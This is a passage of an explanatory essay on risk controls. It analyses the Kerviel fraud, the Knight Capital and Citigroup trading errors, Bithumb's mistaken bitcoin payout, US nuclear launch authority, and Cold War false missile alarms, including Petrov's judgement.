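The desk's limit applied to its net position, which is what it has bought minus what it has sold. The gross position is the sum of the two. Suppose a desk has bought €30 billion of futures and recorded sales of €29.95 billion. Its net position is €50 million, within a €125 million limit, while its gross position is almost €60 billion. A fall in the index costs the desk very little if the sales are real, but if they are invented, the desk has a €30 billion bet that the index will rise.

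Call the purchases *B* and the recorded sales *S*, and suppose that a fraction *q* of those sales does not exist. The desk's true exposure is

$$B-(1-q)S=(B-S)+qS$$

The first term is the net position that the limit covers, and the second can be far larger. In this example, if 1% of the recorded sales are false, the true exposure is about €350 million, nearly three times the limit. Booking errors could produce that exposure even on a desk with no dishonest traders.

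Kerviel entered invented trades that appeared to offset his real ones, and he cancelled them before anyone had to confirm them. His manager checked the desk's net position against the limit, as the job required, and the figure looked fine.

On 24 October 2007 the risk department told the desk that it had exceeded its limit by €10 million because Kerviel had left positions in three shares uncovered overnight. He confirmed the breach, and his manager did not investigate the cause. A week later his hidden bet against the market reached €30 billion.

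A limit on gross positions would have been harder to satisfy with false trades, since each one adds to the total. However, arbitrage desks need large offsetting positions to earn anything, so a low ceiling would shut down legitimate business. The inspectors found that the desk's arbitrage in rival warrants had needed about €916 million of futures in total in the second half of 2007. Client business needed more, but a ceiling of a few billion euros on Kerviel's futures would probably have allowed his real work and stopped him by the spring of 2007.

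The bank could also have noticed Kerviel's position from the cash it required. Exchanges demand deposits on real contracts, and fictitious trades in a bank's own records don't reduce them. From April 2007, Kerviel's main trading account used an average of a quarter of the deposits his division had to post through its Frankfurt broker, and by early November it used up to 60%. The staff who handled deposits only had to cover the total. A monthly breakdown went to one person five levels above Kerviel, but not to his direct manager or the manager above him.

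### Seventy-four alerts

The final report lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, most of them from 2007. The inspectors linked 39 directly to his hidden positions and 25 indirectly, and established no link for the other 10. The interim report's categories add up to 75 because the inspectors later dropped and reclassified a few alerts. The figure of 39 is more useful than that total because the interim report did not sort the alerts by their connection to the fraud.

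Some alerts involved huge sums. In April 2007, accountants noticed that two off-balance-sheet accounts for Kerviel's main trading centre had moved by €52 billion and €54 billion. Others involved odd details, such as a trade due to mature on a Saturday.

The first 38 direct alerts did not expose Kerviel because they kept ending in the same way. Someone asked him for an explanation, he gave one or cancelled the trade, and the discrepancy disappeared. The alerts were therefore not independent. If each had had an independent 10% chance of exposing him, the chance of missing all 38 would have been under 2%. Staff resolved the discrepancies, as the procedures required, but seldom checked whether his answer was true or told a superior about it, because the procedures did not require that. Kerviel also varied his methods, so he rarely had to explain himself to the same people. He forged emails on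 seven occasions.

At Société Générale many people each saw a small anomaly and nobody put them together, whereas staff at Credit Suisse knew that Archegos was over its limits and negotiated about it. The total of 74 alerts makes the failure look more obvious than it was, because the inspectors collected them from several departments after they knew what had happened. The market risk team, which raised 25 of them, blamed recurring problems with how computers recorded trades. It is hard to judge how worried staff should have been without knowing how many alerts an honest trader on a busy desk sets off.

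Kerviel's managers had more context, but he had no direct manager for two and a half months in early 2007, between one manager's resignation in January and his replacement's start in April. During the gap, the desk's most senior trader formally approved most of its results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading centre. By the end of that month his hidden bet had grown to more than €5 billion. The lack of a manager can't be the whole explanation, since Kerviel had hidden smaller positions from the previous manager and built much larger ones under the next.

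The new manager had no trading background and trusted his traders to answer questions. He did not regularly use the tools that showed their trades and the sources of their profits. His boss knew that he was inexperienced but gave him little help. Both were busy, because trading volumes had doubled in a year, the middle office was short of staff, and the American mortgage crisis was affecting other parts of the business. Kerviel's warrants seemed to be among the least risky products they supervised.

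They still missed several strong signals:

- **His profits.** Kerviel said he had made €25 million from arbitrage in rival warrants. The inspectors could account for only about €3 million.
- **Large loans.** In July 2007 the division's treasurer told the manager two levels above Kerviel that his trading centre had borrowed €500 million twice. The manager asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew the loans.
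- **Letters from Eurex, the futures exchange.** In November 2007 Eurex wrote twice about Kerviel's trading. One question mentioned purchases of 6,000 DAX contracts in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion, or almost ten times the desk's limit. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his direct manager, who did not react.
- **His holidays.** Kerviel avoided taking time off, when a colleague might have looked after his positions. A manager raised this four times and accepted his reasons.

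Some of these signals were easier to misread than they look now. Other trading centres also had cash balances above €1 billion, and those balances mixed trading results with loans and share purchases. Eurex did not ask about Kerviel's total volume, was wrong about the direction of his positions, and never answered the bank's offer of a conference call. Fimat, the group's brokerage, was also looking into his business. Its investigators suggested contacting the bank about the growing volume of orders, but its managers thought it was too early.

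### How the bank found out

Kerviel was caught through false trades that hid his 2007 profit, not his new bet. At the end of December he had eight of them on the books, which cancelled out the €1.5 billion he had made that year. In early January he named a different firm as the other party to the trades, and on 7 January the risk department's systems showed a very large exposure to that firm. Staff suspected an error because the amount was so high.

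On 8 January an employee asked Kerviel about the trades and accepted an answer she later admitted she had not understood. He cancelled them the next day, the warning disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed. If he was buying at an even pace, he held about €19 billion of futures on the evening of the 8th and bought another €30 billion by the 18th.

The accounting department found the trades again on 15 January while calculating how much capital the bank needed to hold against its risks. It was using data from 8 January, before Kerviel had cancelled the trades, and they added about €3 billion to the calculation. Cancelling them no longer stopped the questions. Accountants who did not understand his replies kept asking, although one later described his own email on the subject as overzealous.

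At a meeting on the 17th, Kerviel changed his story and named a different firm. The next day he produced a forged email to support it. A manager who knew someone at that firm suggested calling him on Saturday, and the bank learned from the call that the trades did not exist. Until then, nearly all the bank's information about the trades had come from Kerviel.

### What did his superiors know?

Kerviel admits covering up his bets but says several superiors knew about his trading, according to Investment Week's *SocGen rogue trader Kerviel sentenced to five years in prison*. The inspectors concluded that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew his methods or the size of his positions.

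Kerviel's version is partly true. From November 2004 he and his first manager exchanged emails about bets that he opened and closed within a day, which had nothing to do with his job, and the bank tolerated these bets for years. But tolerating small bets within a day is very different from approving a €49 billion position. The false trades and forged emails are also hard to explain if everyone above him knew, although he might have needed them to deceive the control staff even if his managers were deliberately ignoring what he did.

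In February 2008 the bank's inspectors had found no sign that anyone helped Kerviel, but by May they suspected a middle-office assistant of helping him. The assistant had entered almost 15% of Kerviel's invented trades and had emailed him a figure very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, so they left it to the courts to decide whether he had knowingly helped.

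In 2015 the police officer who had led the original inquiry told a judge that she had come to believe Kerviel's superiors must have known about his positions. Her opinion is a reason not to rely solely on the bank's report about its own managers, though it is not a court finding.

A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and computer abuse. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, annulled the damages on 19 March 2014, as the deputy Alauzet noted in *Question écrite n° 57781* (2014), but the criminal conviction stood. Kerviel was due to leave prison that September, according to Fortune's *French rogue trader Kerviel to go free next week* (2014).

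In September 2016 the appeal court in Versailles set the damages at €1 million, about 0.02% of the original €4.9 billion, as Avis d'experts reported in *Former trader Kerviel to pay back €1 million, not €4.9 billion*. The court held that serious failings in the bank's controls had made Kerviel's actions possible, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. This supports his complaint that the bank shared the blame, but it does not establish that his managers knew what he was doing, because a bank can have terrible controls without anyone in charge noticing. Legit.ng's 2026 profile, *Meet Jérôme Kerviel, often called the world's poorest man*, still gives the damages as €1 million.

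The Versailles ruling also reopened an argument about the €2.2 billion tax deduction that the French state had granted the bank for the loss in 2008, by making it less clear that the bank deserved it. Dufour (2016) wrote in *Affaire Kerviel* that the finance ministry seemed to have decided to recover the money, but that the case was less simple than the press suggested. In February 2017 the deputy Premat was still pressing the government about it in *Question écrite n° 102765*. The deduction passed about 45% of the net loss on to French taxpayers.

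## Knight Capital and Citigroup: slips carried out by trading machines

Kerviel took thirteen trading days to buy €49 billion of futures, and he lied to colleagues to hide the position. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital built up $6.65 billion of unwanted share positions in 45 minutes because a technician had missed one of eight servers. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London created a $444 billion sell order by typing the right number into the wrong box. Regulators found no concealment in either case, and the machines worked as people had set them up. The leverage came less from borrowing than from how much trading a few seconds of human work could start.

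### Knight's eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split a customer's order, known as the parent, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In the summer of 2012 Knight added code to SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

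The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Programmers reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg without a working stop, and did not retest the function.

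Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician did not copy it to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed the omission. Leaving old code in place, moving a counter, reusing a switch and missing a server would each have been harmless alone.

On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. While filling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. By the end, it owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined value of those positions.

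Knight probably caused part of that loss by moving prices against itself. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

### How speed made the omission dangerous

A clerk who made the same mistake by hand, repeating a finished order every ten seconds, would have made 270 unwanted trades in 45 minutes. At Knight's average position of about $1,660 per trade, those trades would have totaled roughly $450,000 of shares, and a 7% loss would have been about $31,000. Knight's machines made almost 15,000 times as many trades in the same period. The SEC wrote that such speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". This applies to any machine that repeats a mistake, including an AI agent carrying out a mistaken set-up.

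Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error called "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace, the account would have passed that limit in less than a second. If the account took in all the unwanted shares, it ended at about 3,300 times the limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Another trading group at Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

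Technology staff then looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault.

After the loss, Knight had serious trouble meeting its capital requirements. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* describes the firm as almost bankrupt. The following July, its parent company combined with a rival, GETCO. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

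Knight's management shared the blame with the technician. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. Because of poor management, the later fault reached the market and there was no automatic stop. The speed of trading then allowed an ordinary fault to threaten the whole firm within an hour.

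### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's error. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) covers the bank's conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) covers its safety and soundness. Citigroup's London trading company settled with both regulators.

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index. To hedge part of the bank's resulting exposure, the trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. One of the usual tools for building the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of index units. The trader entered 58 million in the units box, and each unit was worth $7,684.40.

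The trader checked the result, but an outside price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price of each unit. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which matched the size of the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override. A final window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table uses the FCA's figures to show what happened to the basket at each stage in the bank's systems.

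| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's intended sale | | $58 million |
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale over the rest of the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
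| Sold before the trader cancelled | | $1.4 billion |

The bank sold only 0.3% of the basket, but that was 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. The bank lost $48 million, nearly the intended value of the whole order.

The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The second fine also covered four years of weak trading controls, so it does not measure the harm from this one slip.

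### Why Citigroup lost less

Part of the difference is luck. At 09:07, eleven minutes after the order went in, the trader opened a separate risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected to see a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising share prices, but the screen showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and it was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

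The bank's monitoring teams did not help. One was covering for absent colleagues and had 284 alerts about these orders on its system. While prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read news services to find out what was happening. Another team, whose software filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

Knight's loss was almost ten times as large as Citigroup's. Knight built up positions about one and a half times as fast and lost about twice as much per dollar of position. The largest factor was how long each error ran, which was 45 minutes at Knight and 14 at Citigroup. Staff at both firms could see the problem on their screens, but the Citigroup trader recognised the order and could cancel it, while Knight's staff did not know where the positions came from.

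### Hard limits and warnings that people can dismiss

A hard limit blocks an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft limit produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. The hard limits in Citigroup's order system blocked $248 billion of the basket, but the soft limits did not block any of it.

The hard limits let the rest through because they applied to each stock separately. The main limit allowed up to $2 billion per stock, so a basket of hundreds of stocks could be enormous without breaching it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, but the bank had never introduced one in London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident.

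A limit also has to be low enough to block smaller errors. New York's was $4 billion, 69 times the sale the London trader intended and almost three times what the bank sold. It would have blocked this basket but not a mistaken one worth $3.9 billion. A hard limit linked to each stock's normal trading volume would have stopped smaller errors too, and the FCA found that it would also have blocked every order in this basket. Citigroup already used one for orders that took a different route to market. Within two weeks of the incident, it extended that limit to the trader's route, added the $4 billion basket limit and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

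Low limits interfere with legitimate trades, so staff have a reason to raise them. One Citigroup control suspended orders when a stock's price moved by 5%. In March 2020 the bank raised the trigger to 15% because the pandemic had made markets turbulent, and nobody reviewed the new setting until after the 2022 error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The looser setting had stayed in place after the reason for it had passed, as had the low margin that Credit Suisse gave Archegos.

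People also get used to warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same London desk closed a pop-up about price limits and sent out a basket with the wrong settings, at a small cost to the bank. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader said these pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The price feed was down on 2 May 2022, so another pop-up probably seemed routine. One warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the size of the whole basket, but it showed only that the value could not be found for lack of market data.

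Dismissing warnings becomes a habit because most of them are harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trader gets 2,500 warnings a year and one of them points to a serious error. If each takes two minutes to read, dismissing them all unread saves about 83 hours and is the right call 99.96% of the time. But if the one real error costs $48 million, each unread warning costs the bank an average of $19,200. The trader may never learn this, because years can pass without a serious error, and each harmless warning makes the next one easier to ignore.

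This is a plausible account of the habit, but the regulators did not publish how often the pop-ups appeared or how often they were warranted. The bank may not have known either, since its auditors had reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether overrides in the order system were appropriate.

A bank can make warnings more useful by issuing fewer of them, putting the most serious at the top, and making the trader type in the total value before continuing. Warnings would still be less reliable than a hard limit, because someone in a hurry can make a mistake anyway.

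### Slow release and emergency stops

Staged release means carrying out an action in portions, so that people have time to notice a mistake before most of the action takes effect. Citigroup's trading system did this by dividing each order into slices that followed the stock's usual trading pattern through the day. The slicing was meant to get a fair average price, but it also meant the bank had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled.

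Knight had also staged its installation, updating a few servers each day. This gave it several chances to find the missing copy, but nobody checked the servers between stages. The orders that would trigger the fault did not arrive until the exchange's programme began on 1 August. A staged release helps only if the early stages can reveal the fault and people check the results.

An emergency stop halts an activity before anyone has found the cause of the problem. Let *p* be the chance that something is badly wrong, *L* the loss per minute if it is, and *C* the cost per minute of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

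$$pL > C$$

Knight lost about $10 million per minute on average. If disconnecting the router had cost a hypothetical $100,000 a minute, it would have been worth doing once the chance of a serious fault passed 1%. Senior staff had seen an unusually large position at the opening, so the chance was surely higher. But Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they tried to repair the router while it was running.

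Stopping orders does not undo trades that have already happened, and it can leave a firm with half of a hedge. It also depends on someone noticing the problem. In May 2021, a year before the $444 billion basket, a Citigroup system started sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange discovered the problem, and Citigroup had generated more than a million orders by the time its staff stopped them. Technologists had earlier switched off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug caused this to disable several other checks, including one that should have caught duplicate orders and alerted the monitoring staff.

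### Does automation prevent more slips than it magnifies?

Automation also removes opportunities for human error. A computer can copy a thousand prices without skipping a line, and it applies a hard limit as strictly at the end of a long day as at the start. At Citigroup, a tool was unavailable, so the trader typed the order by hand and made the slip. The bank's auditors had found in 2020 that this line of business relied heavily on manual work, including 87 spreadsheets and similar tools. They tested 31 controls, 28 of them manual, and rated only 61% of the 31 as effective. The Prudential Regulation Authority had been pressing the bank to automate more of its controls.

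This is a good argument for automating routine work and checks, but it doesn't show whether automation reduces total losses. The regulators' findings contain no error rates for comparable manual and automated trading. If automation prevents 99% of slips, it lowers the average yearly loss only if each remaining slip costs, on average, less than 100 times as much as a manual one. Knight's slip cost far more than 100 times as much as the imaginary clerk's, but it is an extreme case and a poor guide to the average slip. Automation probably makes slips rarer and the worst ones larger. Without an automatic stop, fewer slips may not be worth the risk for a firm that one bad hour could ruin.

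### Bithumb: a mistake the firm could reverse

In February 2026 the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb made a much larger payment error but lost far less. It meant to give 249 customers a total of 620,000 won (about $420) in a promotion, but an employee entered bitcoin as the unit, and the customers' accounts showed 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $41 billion. Jin (2026) reported in *Bithumb’s Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges* that at the end of September 2025 Bithumb held only 175 bitcoins of its own and 42,619 for customers.

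Like the Citigroup trader, the Bithumb employee entered the right number in the wrong unit. Such a slip multiplies the amount by the price of one unit, which was 7,684 dollars at Citigroup and about 98 million won at Bithumb. A second person who checks only the digits would miss the error, because they look correct. An employee at the broker Samsung Securities made a similar mistake in 2018, entering shares instead of cash for a dividend, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026).

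Bithumb noticed the error after about 20 minutes and halted trading and withdrawals 15 to 20 minutes later. By then customers had sold 1,788 of the bitcoins, but Bithumb could take back the other 618,212 by correcting its own records (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Bithumb recovers most of 620,000 Bitcoins erroneously sent in promotion*, 2026). It also recovered 93% of what customers had sold, leaving about 125 bitcoins missing, worth some $8 million at that day's price. The sales briefly pushed down the price on the exchange, and Bithumb paid affected users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) (Lee, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*, 2026).

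Knight and Citigroup could not erase their trades in this way, because other firms had bought and sold real shares. Bithumb's case shows that a very large mistake can cost a firm little if the firm can undo it before other people act on it. Bithumb would not have had that chance for long. If recipients had withdrawn the bitcoins in time, they would have taken real coins that belonged mostly to other customers.

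The case also shows that a system should check each payment against the funds available for it. Bizhankook reported that Bithumb compared its records with its actual holdings only once a day, while its competitor Upbit did so every five minutes. Frequent comparisons find an error sooner, but blocking payments that exceed a limit can prevent it. A limit based on Bithumb's total holdings would still have allowed a mistaken payment of more than 42,000 bitcoins. Bithumb did not have a separate wallet containing only the promotion's budget, which would have capped the error at $420.

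South Korean regulators inspected the major exchanges and found similar weaknesses at others, several of which compared customers' assets with their records only every 24 hours, according to MLex's *South Korea tightens crypto-exchange controls after Bithumb mistaken payout* (2026). Digital Today reported that the regulators planned to encourage more levels of approval for larger sums and to require independent checks when staff enter payments. These checks will need to cover the unit as well as the number.

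## Nuclear launch authority and false alarms

Bithumb took back most of its mistaken payment by correcting its own records, but nobody can recall or disarm an American nuclear missile after launch, so a check on a mistaken order has to work beforehand. The president of the United States can order the use of any of the nearly 4,000 weapons in the country's nuclear stockpile without anyone else's agreement, a power called sole authority. It lets one person, by talking for a few minutes, affect far more than anyone at Knight or Citigroup could.

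The president's authority over the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a way to control the military. Generals and the Secretary of War drew up and approved the order to bomb Hiroshima with little involvement from President Harry Truman (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). Truman took control of any further use in August 1945, and a 1948 policy paper reserved the decision for the president. During the Cold War, some commanders had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. Presidents gradually withdrew these permissions, apparently ending the last in 1992, as the risk of an unwanted launch came to outweigh the benefit of a faster response.

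### How an order reaches the crews

A launch order could start with the military warning the president of an attack or with the president contacting the military. In the first case, satellites detect the heat of missile engines almost at once, and ground radars can track the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Officers at several command posts assess the data and bring in more senior people, until someone connects the president. The order then goes through these steps:

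1. The president picks a prepared strike from a book in the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries nearby. If there is time, planners can draw up a new option.
2. The president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity and does not launch anything.
3. The command centre at the Pentagon sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters with the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.
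4. The crews compare codes in the message with codes from their own safes.
5. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines need about 15 minutes.

Only at the bottom of the launch chain does more than one person have to agree. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people.

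Suppose each crew had an independent 1% chance of voting to launch when it should not. The chance of two or more votes would be

$$1-0.99^5-5\times0.01\times0.99^4\approx0.1\%$$

and the real risk is lower still, because the crews also need the unlocking codes. Now suppose the president sends a genuine but mistaken order and each crew has a 50% chance of refusing it. The missiles stay in the ground only if at least four of the five crews refuse, which happens about 19% of the time. The voting rule makes it hard for a few officers to start a war, and almost as hard for a few officers to prevent one.

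The crews also have little basis for judging whether an order is justified. They can confirm that it is genuine, but they sit in underground bunkers and know almost nothing about why the president gave it.

### What advisers can do

Advisers can inform and argue with the president, but the president does not need their agreement to order a nuclear launch, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

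Officers must refuse an illegal order. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be necessary and proportionate and must distinguish military targets from civilians. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information before doing anything. He thought it implausible, but possible, that senior officers would carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

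The law gives less protection in a war. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, describes a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. He thinks it would be proportionate if planners could show it would work. Weaver is not very worried that a president will order a launch out of the blue, but he sees little protection against a president who behaves erratically during a war.

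Officials have sometimes tried to add their own checks on a president's launch orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if Trump gave such an order. Officers did not have to follow either instruction, and neither man had the power to block the president.

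### Why nobody else has to agree

Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from nearby submarines might take half that. Some analysts estimate that detecting the missiles, briefing the president and transmitting orders would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wondered how anyone could reason about "a blip on a radar scope" in six minutes.

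Cold War planners wanted the Soviet Union to believe that it could not prevent retaliation by striking first, so they avoided anything that might delay or block a launch order. A second person with a veto might be unreachable or already dead. This explains the US president's sole authority to order a launch better than the idea that one person judges best. John F. Kennedy said that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that "history had given him this power".

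The ten-minute limit applies mainly to launching land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. A president can wait instead, because submarines at sea would probably survive, and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis.

Other nuclear states publish less about their rules, so comparisons are tentative. The leaders of Britain and France also make the decision personally. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have communications briefcases like the president's, but outsiders do not know whether either must consent to a launch. India and Pakistan give the decision to councils, and China's top party leaders probably decide together. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the country's command system.

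### November 1979: test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. A test simulation of an attack had entered the live warning system. Operators had seen false warnings before, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this one had all the signs of an all-out attack.

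In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, now declassified as part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response to the false alarm. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Some satellites and radars also sent their data directly to other command posts. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed contradictions within a minute. An emergency conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. By then the air defence forces had begun to react. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

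Test software had somehow moved into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, says early news reports distorted the event by blaming someone for loading the wrong tape. The error was still mainly human, because people chose to run tests on a computer connected to the live system. The Air Force later built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

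Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 missiles, and eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was reassuring the president about his own department, but he was writing within two weeks of the event.

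### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), NORAD then told SAC that it had no sign of a launch. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

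NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Officers soon realised the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the supposed attack followed no sensible pattern, and the numbers differed between command posts.

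The chip failure was a machine fault, but people had designed a line test that could look like an attack and had given NORAD no way to see what it was sending to the other posts. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and caused another false warning. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message, and SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

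Even the checks had side effects. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under the procedure for such conferences, an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off, and took off after NORAD confirmed there was no threat. Soviet officers could have misread the flight as preparation for war. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an unnamed American official could offer only the hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

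Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is a reaction to a false report but is still many steps from ordering an attack.

The date of one famous story from this period is uncertain. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of about 250 incoming missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the known time of the June alarm. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980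 US false alarms* (2023) also notes disagreements among the accounts.

### How many warnings went further

False or ambiguous readings were common. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four warnings reached the next level, a threat assessment conference. Two were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, and the others came from a falling rocket body that looked like a missile on radar and a Soviet training launch that seemed to threaten the United States. No warning had ever reached the highest level, which would have brought in the president.

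This was a better arrangement than Citigroup's, which let one trader dismiss all 711 warnings he received. Officers closed most warnings at a low level and took only the most serious to senior people. But passing a warning upwards takes time, and there may not be much. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, once received a call about a missile that a submarine had supposedly launched off Oregon. He said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

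### Petrov's judgement

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The centre's new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, but he told them the warning was false.

Petrov later gave interviewers several reasons for reporting a false alarm. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had detected no missiles, although any missiles would not yet have been within range. He also said he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

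The warning system malfunctioned, and the officer stopped the error from spreading by declining to report the alarm as genuine. His strongest reason was a guess that an American attack would involve more than a few missiles. He could have been wrong, since a small strike on Soviet leaders might have used only a few. An officer who always passed on what the screen showed would have been more predictable, but would have provided no check on the system.

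Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so it is not certain that he prevented a nuclear war. But relations were very tense, as Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have reacted to a confirmed warning. The story also relies heavily on Petrov's own memory, whereas official records from the time describe the American alarms.

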